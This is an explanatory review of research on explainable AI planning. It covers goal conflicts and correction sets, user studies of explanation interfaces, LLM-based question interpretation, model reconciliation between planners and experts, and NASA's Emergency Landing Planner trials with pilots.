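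*A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) suggests telling the user what all the possible alternatives have in common. It uses *plan properties*, which are statements that are true or false of a plan, such as "the meat reaches the butcher" or "the truck never uses the bridge". A *plan-property dependency* exists when every plan with one property also has another. For example, in every plan that makes both deliveries, the truck returns after minute 40. Because this holds for every plan the model allows, the dispatcher doesn't have to keep looking for a route that makes both deliveries and gets the truck back sooner.

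### Conflicts and corrections

When the properties are goals, the most important dependencies are conflicts. A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although there is a plan for every smaller subset. The dispatcher's three goals form such a set, because she can have any two of them but not all three. If she also wanted the driver to take a letter to the grocer, the four goals would still be impossible together, but the letter wouldn't be part of the conflict.

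A *minimal correction set* is a set of goals that the dispatcher can give up to make the rest achievable, and from which she couldn't restore any goal without creating a conflict again. She has three to choose from, each containing one goal: the meat, the cereals or the deadline.

Fouilhé and colleagues illustrate both ideas with a family's evening. A parent wants to go shopping (worth 1 point), cook dinner (2) and take the children to a match (3). Cooking and the match both take place in the evening, so they conflict. The only minimal unsolvable subset is {cooking, match}, and the minimal correction sets are {cooking} and {match}. Giving up the match leaves 3 points and giving up cooking leaves 4, so the best choice is to go shopping and take the children to the match.

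The two kinds of set are closely related. A *hitting set* contains at least one goal from every conflict, and it is minimal if it would miss a conflict without any one of its goals. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts:

MCS = HIT(MUS)

A plan can achieve all the remaining goals if and only if at least one goal has been dropped from every set of conflicting goals.

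The relation is trivial when there is only one conflict. Suppose the parent also wants to visit a grandmother (2 points), and the visit clashes with the match but not with cooking. The conflicts are now {cooking, match} and {match, visit}. Giving up the match resolves both and loses 3 points. The other minimal correction is to give up cooking and the visit, which loses 4. The parent should now skip the match, even though it is still the most valuable activity, because it conflicts with two others.

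Both corrections count as minimal, even though one contains more goals than the other. The sets also contain no point values, so software can list them before anyone has decided what each goal is worth. This suits people like Smith's rover scientists, who work that out while they plan.

### From the sets to an answer

Suppose the parent's current plan includes shopping, cooking and the visit. To answer "why not the match?", Fouilhé and colleagues' software looks for conflicts that consist of the match and goals the plan already meets. It removes the match from each conflict, and the remaining goals are the obstacles. To answer "how could we go to the match?", it looks for corrections that keep the match, and removes from them any goals the current plan doesn't meet.

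Q is the set of goals in the question, T contains the goals the plan meets, and F contains those it doesn't. "Min" keeps only the sets that don't contain another set on the list.

- why not Q: min { C \ Q, for every conflict C that lies within T ∪ Q }
- how Q: min { R \ F, for every correction R that shares no goal with Q }

The table compares the parent's question with one from the dispatcher, whose plan makes both deliveries.

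| | The dispatcher asks about the deadline | The parent asks about the match |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | {meat, cereals, deadline} | {cooking, match} and {match, visit} |
| "Why not?" | It conflicts with the two deliveries together. | It conflicts with cooking, and it also conflicts with the visit. |
| "How could I?" | Give up one delivery. | Give up both cooking and the visit. |

If the software displayed only "that conflicts with A and B", neither person could tell whether giving up A would be enough. It would be enough for the dispatcher but not for the parent.

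Sometimes the software finds no conflict, so the plan can include the goal without giving up any others. This happens because the planner in these systems only has to meet the goals the user has insisted on, and may leave out others even when it could meet them. A goal may also be impossible on its own, in which case giving up other goals doesn't help.

### Why the lists can become enormous

Suppose a family wants to do ten one-hour activities but has only five free hours. No six activities fit, so there are 210 minimal conflicts. The family can resolve them all by dropping any five activities, so there are 252 corrections. With 20 activities and ten hours, there are 167,960 conflicts and 184,756 corrections. In the worst case, both numbers grow exponentially with the number of goals.

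Finding the conflicts can also take a long time. One method in the 2020 paper by Eifler and colleagues starts with all the goals and asks a planner whether a plan exists. If not, it tries every set with one goal fewer, and so on. A set without a plan is a minimal conflict if removing any one of its goals makes a plan possible. The number of calls to the planner can grow exponentially too, and for each set without a plan, the planner must prove that none exists, which planners often struggle to do. Answering a single question is easier, because the software can treat the goal in the question as compulsory and search only among the others.

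In the user studies below, the software had computed all the conflicts beforehand, so participants could get answers quickly. That works only if the list of goals is fixed. An expert who thinks of a new goal after seeing a plan may have to wait for the software to compute the new conflicts.

### Do people choose better goals with these explanations?

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2021), in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, tested the method on lay participants from Prolific. They used three tasks, with 40 people in each:

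- **Parent's Afternoon:** a parent drives family members to activities and does the shopping. Opening times and deadlines cause the conflicts.
- **Transport:** two trucks deliver five packages, and the goals compete for fuel.
- **Rovers:** a Mars rover takes pictures and soil samples and sends the data to a satellite. Energy, storage and time windows all limit it.

Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, which the planner wasn't given. Participants had up to about 30 minutes to choose goals, look at the resulting plan and try again. Half of them could also ask why a plan didn't meet a goal or why there was no plan. Everyone received £5, plus a bonus of £1.50, £2 or £2.50 for reaching 60%, 80% or 100% of the maximum value.

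The people with explanations had the clearest advantage in Parent's Afternoon. In Transport, their average and median results were higher only after about 12 minutes, and in Rovers they were higher only during the first 21 minutes. Eifler and colleagues suggest that Transport was fairly easy without explanations and that Rovers was hard even with them. In Rovers, both groups had reached only about 80% of the maximum value after 30 minutes.

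A later conference version, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022), reports results for 100 people per task. It uses the same design, so it is best read as a larger version of the same study, not an independent replication. The table gives its p-values for the difference in average plan value. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if explanations had no effect.

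| Task | Goals | Conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Transport | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The explanations were associated with better choices in two of the three tasks. In Rovers, which is closest to the work of real mission planners, people without explanations eventually did as well as those with them. The paper gives p-values but shows the size of the advantage only as curves on a chart, so readers can estimate only roughly how much the explanations helped.

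### People who came back

Eifler and colleagues invited participants to return for later tasks and kept them in the same group. Of the 40 people who did the Rovers task in the 2021 version, 17 had used the software before, ten without explanations and seven with them. Returning participants did better than newcomers in both groups, and the advantage of having explanations was larger among returning participants.

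With so few people, this is weak evidence. In the 2022 version, returning participants with explanations again outperformed newcomers with explanations (p = 0.05 after 30 minutes). Their advantage over returning participants without explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.40).

Eifler and colleagues attribute the better results to experience with the software. This is plausible because newcomers have to learn the task and the tool at once. But participants chose whether to come back, and those who had enjoyed the first task or done well in it may have been more likely to return. Also, an hour of practice with the software doesn't teach someone how to operate a rover.

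### People who asked nothing

The researchers removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question. In the 2021 version, they removed 11 of the group's original 50 people, nine of them in Transport. The comparison group had no questions to ask, so the researchers couldn't identify and remove similar people there.

Excluding participants who never ask questions from the explanation group alone can make explanations look useful even if they do nothing. Suppose a quarter of all participants put in little effort, never ask questions and reach 50% of the maximum value, while everyone else reaches 80%. The comparison group includes both kinds of participants and averages 72.5%. The explanation group includes only those who reach 80%, so the explanations would seem to add 7.5 percentage points.

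The bias could also be in the opposite direction if some people asked no questions because they found the task easy. In Parent's Afternoon, the researchers removed nobody for asking no questions, which seems to protect the strongest result from this bias. However, 14 of the 20 people in that study's explanation group had already taken part in Transport. If the researchers invited back only people who had asked questions there, the earlier exclusions also affected who was in this group.

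Comparing all participants by their randomly assigned group would avoid the problem. It would also be more useful in practice, because an organisation that installs such software can't remove the staff who ignore it. One participant in the explanation group avoided asking questions and described themselves as "not a person who would like to ask questions".

### What participants still wanted to know

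In the 2021 version, people who got no explanations wrote down what they would have liked explained. Seven wanted to know which goals conflicted. This supports the choice of method. But 13 wanted to know what the planning model allowed, such as whether a truck could leave a package for the other truck to collect, or whether a child's guitar could stay at the music lesson.

Eifler and colleagues think this is mostly because participants had little time to learn the tasks. A domain expert would already know whether trucks can exchange packages at her depot, but she would need to find out whether the model includes these exchanges. If it doesn't, the software may report a conflict between two deliveries that her drivers could easily resolve.

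Three of the people given explanations were unsure how to read a conflict. They wondered whether meeting one goal ruled out only one of the other goals or all of them. By definition, meeting that goal rules out only meeting all the others together, so giving up any one of the others resolves that conflict.

Other participants wanted to know why goals conflict. One asked, "why are so many goals incompatible with taking grandma shopping?" A list of conflicts can't answer this, because it shows which goals conflict but not the deadline or fuel limit that causes the conflict. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann therefore look for the smallest loosening of a limit that removes the conflict (*Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, 2022). The dispatcher would learn that she can make both deliveries and get the truck back if she moves the deadline from minute 40 to minute 45.

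In their example, a rover can send data only between times 4 and 6, which is too short for two particular samples. The software tries longer windows and finds that the window would have to open three units earlier or close one unit later. Opening at 3 and closing at 7 would also work, but the software omits this option because closing at 7 is enough by itself. Someone who knows the satellite's orbit can then judge whether either change is possible. Crosscheck, a tool for the people who plan the Perseverance rover's activities, also gives advice on relaxing constraints.

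Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann focus on computing such answers quickly. Their algorithms reuse results from one loosened problem in the next, which was faster than solving each problem separately. This speedup does not show how much the answers help people.

### A language model as interpreter

Participants in these studies chose their questions from a menu. Fouilhé and colleagues, who drew their question types from interviews at a manufacturing company, built a version that lets people type questions in their own words. A large language model translates between everyday language and the software that computes plans and conflicts.

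If someone types "do I have time to buy shoes?", the language model translates this into a "can" question about the shopping goal. Separate algorithms then find the relevant conflicts, and the language model turns the result into a sentence. Before giving the answer, the system shows its interpretation of the question so the user can spot mistakes. Users can also ask follow-up questions, such as which of several conflicts matters most.

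Fouilhé and colleagues justify this division of work partly by saying that language models can't reliably solve complex planning tasks alone. But one of the papers they cite for this, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), concludes almost the opposite. Its current version reports an experiment in which several language models and conventional planners attempted 360 newly created tasks, and a separate program checked the language models' plans.

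| System | Tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |

Fouilhé and colleagues had good reason not to let their language model plan, because they used GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1. But as a general statement about language models, the claim is out of date or at least disputed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) calls the results of Corrêa and colleagues a turning point. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) still cites evaluations that found language models unreliable, but those evaluations covered older models, up to OpenAI's o1 generation.

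There are still good reasons to leave the planning to other software. The tasks in the comparison required only a valid plan, without the times and quantities that many real plans involve, and the language models needed far more computing power. Language models also can't guarantee that a plan is valid or that they will find one if it exists. This last limitation matters most for explaining conflicts, because the software has to establish that no plan includes both cooking and the match before it can tell the parent that they conflict. A language model's failure to find such a plan doesn't prove that none exists.

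### Does conversation help people plan?

Fouilhé and colleagues compared their chat system with a menu of fixed questions and template answers. Their 131 lay participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's day with 19 activities, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. They received £4.20, plus up to £5 depending on the value they reached. They chose only which activities to include and never saw the plans, so the study tested how well they chose goals.

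The activities were worth 37 points together, but a plan could earn at most 27. The best solution in the paper leaves out the parent's drink with friends, even though its 3 points are the highest value of any activity. In the earlier studies, people often started with the most valuable goals. Anyone who did that here and refused to give up the drink would have missed this solution, so the task is a reasonable test of whether people understand conflicts.

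| | Chat | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average value reached, of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average time in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in value was not statistically significant. Individual results varied by more than 4 points around the average, so a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 2 points or more. Chat might have a small benefit that the study missed, but there is no sign of a large one.

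The chat group asked half as many questions, but could get more information from each. "Can I add any other goals?" counted as one question, although the system checked every remaining goal to answer it. On average, each person's questions triggered about 42 checks in total. The extra information didn't noticeably improve people's choices.

In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to reach a higher value (correlation 0.33), but the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that active users benefited more from the chat. However, the researchers didn't control how many questions anyone asked, so motivated people may have asked more questions and also tried harder.

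The study had no group without explanations, because Eifler and colleagues had already made that comparison. But the earlier task had 13 goals and 25 conflicts, so we can't assume that explanations also helped with 224 conflicts. The analysis again included only people who had used the explanations at least once. Since both groups had explanations this time, this exclusion is less likely to favour one group, but it still could if one interface discouraged more people from using the explanations.

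### How accurate were the answers?

The researchers checked 100 randomly selected questions and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly, meaning that it identified both the type of question and the goals. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 84% to 95%. At 91%, someone who asks 11 questions can expect the system to misread about one of them. Participants also took many questions from the system's suggestions, which are probably easier to translate than an expert's shorthand.

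Most of the errors were in how the system handled a question. Sometimes it asked for clarification unnecessarily, which only wasted time. At other times it treated a new question as a follow-up and passed it to the part of the system that words the answers, without first computing the conflicts. This is more serious because the reply may not be based on any calculation.

Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the summarised explanations were accurate. The language model has to reduce a long list of conflicts to a sentence or two, and a small change in wording can make the summary wrong. For the parent, going to the match means giving up both cooking and the visit, so a summary with "cooking or the visit" would be incorrect.

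This particular mistake would show up as soon as the parent insisted on both the match and the visit, because the planner would find no plan. If a summary wrongly described the match as impossible, the error would be harder to catch, since the parent would probably stop trying. A check of the summaries should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

### Feeling helped and planning better

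Participants rated the chat system as significantly more helpful than the templates for improving their plans and making the task easier, but they chose goals of almost the same value with both. Similarly, in the 2022 study by Eifler and colleagues, people rated the explanations at about 6 out of 7 in all three tasks, even though the explanations improved their choices in only two of them and made no significant difference to the results in the third, Rovers.

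This isn't surprising, because participants couldn't know how they would have done without the explanations. Someone who asks why there is no plan, learns which goals conflict and then finds a plan will feel that the answer helped. But she might have found the same plan a few minutes later by trial and error, as the comparison group in Rovers seems to have done.

The ratings may still reflect a real benefit, because a dispatcher who plans every day may value chat if it makes the work less tiring, even if her plans stay the same. But researchers can measure effort separately, for example by counting failed attempts. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, the chat group seemed to reach good results in fewer attempts, especially early on, but this difference wasn't significant either, and the group saved no time overall.

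The performance scores can also miss a benefit, because fixed points don't let a dispatcher decide that her deadline isn't worth giving up a delivery. Fouilhé and colleagues suspect that experts would ask more complex questions and use the chat more than lay participants, but they haven't yet tested this.

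## What should be explained when the expert and the planner hold different models?

The comparisons and conflicts described so far come from the planner's model alone. They help a dispatcher who accepts that model and only needs to see what follows from it. If she believes something different about the roads or the meat, the plan may still look wrong to her after a correct explanation. Model reconciliation identifies and corrects the beliefs that cause this.

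### How the software finds the corrections

The procedure by Chakraborti and colleagues needs the planner's model, a plan that is optimal in that model, and an estimate of the person's model. The software breaks both models into small statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm" or "the robot starts at location 1", so that it can list every statement on which they differ. It then searches for an explanation:

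1. Start with the estimate of the person's model.
2. Compute what the planner's plan costs in that model, and what the best plan costs.
3. If the two costs are equal, stop. The corrections made so far are the explanation.
4. Otherwise, change another statement to match the planner's model and return to step 2, trying small sets of corrections before larger ones.

The result is a smallest set of corrections after which the plan is optimal in the person's model.

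Suppose the refrigerated truck is in the workshop. The other truck has to visit the butcher first, so the planner's plan takes 35 minutes. A new dispatcher doesn't know about the 21-minute spoilage limit. She also thinks the drive between the grocer and the butcher takes 10 minutes instead of 15, and the truck holds three packages instead of four. She would visit the grocer first and expects to finish in 20 minutes.

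| What the software corrects | Planner's plan in her model | Best plan in her model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 |
| Truck capacity | 30 | 20 |
| Driving time | 35 | 25 |
| Spoilage limit | 30 | 20 |
| Spoilage limit and driving time | 35 | 35 |

She needs the correct driving time as well as the spoilage limit, because she thinks the meat would reach the butcher at minute 20, just within the limit. The software's explanation leaves out the truck's capacity, which makes no difference to a job with two packages.

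With 20 differences there are more than a million possible sets of corrections, and the software has to find the best plan for each set it tries. Chakraborti and colleagues shorten the search by first trying corrections to actions in the planner's plan or in the plan the person would expect. Their procedure covers only actions with fixed costs, so it couldn't handle spoilage directly. *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to problems with durations and changing quantities such as fuel.

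### Where the estimate of the person's model comes from

Chakraborti and colleagues take this estimate as given. Sometimes a document nearly supplies it. For example, a rescue commander who has only an old map of a building probably expects the robot to follow that map. But no such document exists for a dispatcher with ten years of experience.

A wrong estimate of what the expert knows can make the explanation fail. If the software assumes that the new dispatcher knows the correct driving time, it will tell her only the spoilage limit. Using her own incorrect driving time, she will work out that the meat arrives with a minute to spare and decide that the planner has made a mistake. If the software assumes she knows the spoilage limit too, it won't explain anything.

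In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) criticise relying on such estimates and propose a dialogue that doesn't need one. The person asks about a decision, the software gives a supporting argument, and either side can answer with a counterargument. The dialogue ends when the person indicates that she understands. The dispatcher could object that the meat would arrive after 20 minutes. This would reveal her mistake about the road, and the software could then correct it. The dialogue takes longer than a single message, and it works only if she states her objection.

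### What people did with the corrections

Experiments usually avoid having to estimate a person's model by giving participants one. Chakraborti and colleagues did this in a mock search-and-rescue operation, published in 2019. A robot was inside a damaged building, while a human commander outside had a map made before the disaster, when rubble had not yet blocked some of the paths.

In the first part, participants played the robot. They saw both maps and 12 plans, and for each plan they marked on the commander's map what he needed to know to see that it would work and was the best one. The researchers excluded five people who had misunderstood the instructions, leaving 22. The 12 who could mark as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and mostly marked the smallest sufficient set, as the algorithm would.

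People can therefore produce both kinds of explanation. But participants were instructed to correct a map, so the study doesn't show that they would choose to explain a plan that way. Many added notes in their own words, and some compared the plan's cost with that of other routes. Participants were also more confident that corrections to the map were necessary than that they were sufficient.

In the second part, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether each of the robot's plans was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgment, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost five for getting an explanation. They could skip a map without penalty. The explanation listed either every difference between the maps, only the differences that affected actions in the plan, or the smallest set that showed the plan was optimal.

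Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But the study had no group without access to explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations improved people's judgments. More trust was reasonable in this game because the robot never proposed a plan that couldn't work, but the result doesn't show whether people would have noticed a robot with a faulty map.

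The robot sometimes took the route that looked best on the commander's old map, to have less to explain. These plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best plans, which took an average of 2.5 corrections to the map to explain. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan already matched their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to caution, because the rules included a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible plan, and to the difficulty of finding the best route even on a familiar map.

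The researchers didn't test any of this on domain experts. They recruited participants for the first part by emailing students. Participants in the second part were aged 19 to 31, and the paper doesn't mention any rescue experience.

### Pictures and text

In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) asked whether pictures make corrections easier to understand. They recruited 200 people through Prolific and taught them a small delivery problem with trucks and aeroplanes. The description contained a deliberate error. For some participants, it left out the rule that aeroplanes could fly only between hubs, and for others it gave the wrong starting place for the package.

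Participants first made a plan that worked under the faulty description. The researchers removed 30 people who couldn't do this, because a correction makes sense only for someone who holds the model it corrects. They also removed one person who failed the attention checks. The others learned that the description was wrong and received a correction, either as text alone or with a diagram that highlighted the faulty steps. They then answered seven questions and repaired their plans.

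| | Text and pictures | Text only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 86 | 83 | |
| Correct answers, of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.02 |
| People who repaired their plan | 70% | 63% | 0.41 |
| Average time for a successful repair | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | 0.48 |

Pictures seem to have helped people understand the correction, but there is no clear evidence that they helped people repair their plans. The first result needs some caution because the paper reports 193 people in that test but analysed only 169.

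Eleven people answered at least six questions correctly and still failed to repair their plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute these failures to typing errors and conclude that the questions measure understanding better than the repairs do. They may be right, but a dispatcher needs a plan that works. These results don't show that the people who understood the correction best also made the best plans.

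Seventy of the 169 participants had a background in computer science. The paper calls them experienced users, but they were not logistics experts, and the paper doesn't report recruiting any.

In a 2022 study by Vasileiou and colleagues, participants planned a delivery by a truck that supposedly burned one gallon of fuel per mile but actually burned two. Of the 35 people who received an explanation correcting the figure, 32 produced a plan that worked, compared with nine of the 37 who received no explanation. This shows that people can use a missing fact once they have it. The study provides less evidence about how to find the right correction, because the researchers introduced the error themselves and wrote the explanation by hand.

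### When the models agree but the conclusion is hard to see

A dispatcher with 50 packages may not see why the job takes so long, even when every fact in her model is right. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, call this an *inferential capability gap*. They propose giving her a simpler problem in which the answer to her question is still true.

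The software first turns the question into a claim about every possible plan. It then simplifies the model as far as it can without making the claim false. It can leave out facts, ignore chance, consider only part of the goal, or remove actions unrelated to the question. Finally, it adds a *witness*, such as an example of what happens when someone follows a particular plan.

The simplified problem may be easier than the real one but never harder. Suppose the unrefrigerated truck also has to take flowers to a florist, and traffic may delay it. The dispatcher asks why it can't finish everything in 30 minutes. The software leaves out the florist and the traffic, and the job still takes 35 minutes. The real job can't be quicker, so she can check the answer with just three driving times and a spoilage limit.

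The simplified job has to keep the spoilage limit, because without it the job would take only 25 minutes. The software could demonstrate the limit's effect by showing the truck visiting the grocer first and the meat spoiling on the way. This method keeps the cause and removes everything else it can, unlike Krarup and colleagues' method, which removes a cause to see whether the difference between two plans disappears.

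Choosing the simplest version of an explanation for a particular person would require a measure of how hard she finds each one. Sreedharan and colleagues don't have one, so they use substitutes such as the time an automated solver needs. They also tested the simplifications on 180 participants recruited through Prolific, divided into six groups. Each person read an explanation of why a journey to board a flight couldn't take less than an hour, then chose a way to speed it up.

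| | Fully simplified model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the explanation in characters | 1,493 | 4,596 |
| People who finished in time and passed a check question, of 30 | 27 | 21 |
| Of those, people who gave a correct answer | 22 | 18 |
| Average time for a correct answer | 238 seconds | 394 seconds |
| People satisfied with the explanation | 85% | 90% |

The time saved is the clearest result. Length doesn't explain all of it, because a partly simplified version that still included irrelevant actions took longer to use than one that left them out but had about 40% more text.

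The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a drastic drop in correct answers with the original model, but 18 of 21 people answered correctly with it, a slightly higher share than the 22 of 27 in the other group. Their description fits better if people who ran out of time or failed the check count as failures, which gives 18 of 30 against 22 of 30, but the groups are too small to establish that difference. Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest that the long explanation may have impressed people, but the difference in satisfaction is too small to show this.

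A driver who reads a simplified model without traffic can't tell whether the full model includes it, unless the software shows what was left out. Sreedharan and colleagues require the software to label every simplified model as simplified and, where possible, to explain how it differs from the original.

### When the expert knows more than the planner

Suppose the refrigerated truck is still in the workshop, and the driver of the other truck knows that today's meat is packed in ice and will keep for two hours. He wants to visit the grocer first and finish in 25 minutes. The planner's model doesn't include the ice, so its plan puts the butcher first and takes 35 minutes.

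Software that uses model reconciliation might conclude that the expert doesn't know about the spoilage limit and tell him that unrefrigerated meat lasts only 21 minutes. By the standards of model reconciliation, this is an excellent explanation because it is short and makes the plan optimal in the model the software attributes to him. But he already knew the rule, and it doesn't apply to this load. He loses ten minutes if he accepts the plan, and if he overrides it, the planner will make the same mistake with the next load.

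Every correction has to come from the planner's model, so a better search wouldn't help. Vasileiou and colleagues explicitly assume that the planner's model is correct and complete, and that only the person's model may contain errors. They use "correct and complete" to mean that the planner treats its own model as the truth.

That assumption is reasonable for a new dispatcher but risky for a domain expert. The software can't tell the two apart by their choice of route, because a newcomer who doesn't know about the spoilage limit would also go to the grocer first. Before correcting anyone, the software needs to find out why they expect a different plan. It could present the limit as an assumption: "This plan assumes that the meat spoils after 21 minutes. Is that right for this load?" The newcomer would still learn about the limit, and the driver would have a reason to mention the ice.

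The method in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* could also prompt the driver to supply the missing fact. If the software told him that his route would work with meat that keeps for 25 minutes, he could reply that this meat does.

### Letting the expert correct the planner

Some recent methods still change only the person's model. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), the person proposes a plan, and the software refutes it by naming something that doesn't work in the planner's model. The person's model is updated to match, and this repeats until it contains no more plans. Under this method, the driver would be overruled about the meat even though he is right. The dialogue by Vasileiou and colleagues at least lets him object and doesn't require him to agree. But its purpose is to help him understand the planner's decision, and it can succeed without any change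 to the plan.

In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues mentioned in passing that a person might negotiate and have the robot's model updated. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, gives a formal account of reconciliation in which the user can correct the software's model or suggest actions for its plan. It also covers software with false beliefs, which would include a planner that wrongly treats the meat as about to spoil.

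*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that neither side starts with the full truth. When the person interrupts or does something unexpected, a language model infers who is missing a fact and what that fact is. The paper reports no results, but it proposes an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party. Both would start with true but incomplete facts, so the experiment would test whether they can share information. It wouldn't test what happens when they contradict each other, which is the harder problem for the driver.

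*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed system, which is for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. The system has no formal model of the user. If the user asks why the robot can't open a drawer, a language model searches the robot's records for the obstacle, and the robot might answer that the drawer is already open. If the user replies, "But the drawer is actually closed!", the software overwrites the record and the action becomes available again.

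Besch and colleagues demonstrated such corrections on the real robot, but they gave the commands themselves. They also tested parts of the system in simulation, running 40 situations three times each. The software correctly explained every case in which the robot hadn't registered an object, and about 79% of cases in which some condition for an action wasn't met. The second figure rose to 92% when they added a dictionary of unusual names, such as the IKEA product name that the robot's database used for a kitchen cabinet. One of the researchers scored the answers, as did the same language model that had helped produce them. They have not yet carried out their planned study with users.

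The system accepts corrections only about the current situation, such as whether a drawer is closed. Teaching the robot a new kind of object or action usually takes a specialist. The driver could make his correction himself if the planning model already has an entry for whether a load is on ice. Otherwise, someone has to add one and specify how long ice keeps meat fresh.

Corrections from users can also be wrong. When a user says that a drawer is closed, the software changes the record without checking. The risk is small if the user is sitting in front of the drawer. In a delivery company, other people's plans may depend on the same record. If the driver confuses two loads and reports that the wrong one is on ice, the planner will send out meat that spoils on the way.

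## What did explanations change for pilots?

Most of the experiments described so far used lay participants, but NASA has repeatedly tested one planner with professional pilots, who have their own knowledge of weather, aircraft and airports. A pilot may also know something the planner's model leaves out, such as a passenger's medical condition.

The pilots in these studies had to plan *diversions*, which means choosing another airport when a flight can't safely continue to its destination. Pilots often have little time to decide, and a poor choice can be fatal.

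### What the Emergency Landing Planner computes and shows

NASA developed the Emergency Landing Planner to help crews choose a runway after damage or a failure. Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues (2011), in *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, describe how it works:

1. It places about 1,000 points in the surrounding airspace, including the aircraft's position and an approach point for every runway in range.
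2. It connects each point to its 100 nearest neighbours, which gives about 100,000 possible legs.
3. It estimates the risk of flying each leg.
4. It searches the legs for the safest ways to reach a runway and land, then shortens and smooths the routes.

The search takes less than six seconds, so the planner can update its list as the aircraft moves or the weather changes. The risk estimate covers the weather, the runway, the emergency services, the people living under the approach path and how well the crew can still control the aircraft. These factors interact. For example, an aircraft that has to land unusually fast needs a longer runway or a strong headwind.

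The crew sees the result on a small screen without colour. Each page lists up to five options, starting with the least risky, and gives the airport, runway, runway length, distance and direction. Two-letter codes name the main risks, such as RL for runway length and CE for a low cloud ceiling. Selecting an option draws its route on the navigation display, and another button shows the airport's weather. The codes don't show how serious a risk is, though Meuleau and colleagues say they could have shown this with colour.

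### A long runway in blowing snow

In 2010, five crews of airline pilots each spent two days testing the planner in a full-motion simulator. Each crew faced 16 emergencies with varying damage, weather and locations. Sometimes they had the full planner, sometimes only a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, and sometimes an aid that ranked the runways by risk but ignored the weather on the way and didn't suggest a route.

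In mild weather, the planner didn't measurably improve the crews' performance, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice. In bad weather, it generally led to quicker decisions. In a few particularly hard cases, crews took more than 20 minutes with the simple list and four to five minutes with the planner.

Several crews rejected the planner's advice and chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs. The planner had ranked it low because of blowing snow, poor visibility and a strong crosswind. Nearly every crew that tried to land there crashed. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long, but it had good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews that chose it generally landed safely.

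The pilots did, however, consider how rough the ground was near the approach path, which the planner's model ignored. They also preferred gentler turns and a longer final approach, especially when the aircraft was hard to control. Meuleau and colleagues concluded that the planner needed to incorporate more knowledge about flying. When pilots overrode the planner in this study, they could therefore be making a sensible correction or a fatal mistake.

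The study can't show what explanations contributed, because the three aids differed in what they computed. Meuleau and colleagues also call many of their results anecdotal. The study used only five crews, who became familiar with the scenarios and grew tired on the second afternoon.

### Adding the risk and the reasons

In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) suggested that the pilots might have chosen differently if the display had shown how risky the long runways were. To test how more information affects pilots, they recruited 12 commercial pilots, ten of them captains, and compared three displays of the planner's recommendations.

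| Display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Control | Weather, runway details, a map of the route and ratings of the airport's facilities |
| Value | All of the above, plus the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 34% |
| Logic | All of the above, plus ratings of the flight to the airport, the approach and the runway, with a reason for each |

One reason on the Logic display was "The landing crosswind is too high for a safe landing". The researchers explained during training that a 34% chance of landing at the first attempt didn't mean a 66% chance of crashing, since a pilot can break off an approach and try again.

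The pilots worked through six scenarios on slides, two with each display, without a time limit. For each scenario, they rated the safety of five diversions and ranked them from best to worst. The options appeared in random order so that the pilots couldn't copy the planner's ranking. In three scenarios, the pilots also had relevant information that the planner lacked: a passenger was ill, a windshield had shattered, or the cabin had lost pressure.

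After using each display, the pilots rated seven statements about trust. Their scores were highest with the Logic display and lowest with the Control display, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). The Value display didn't differ significantly from either. All 12 pilots preferred the Logic display, and one said it helped him catch something he would otherwise have missed. However, they didn't rate the planner as significantly more transparent with the Logic display than with the others.

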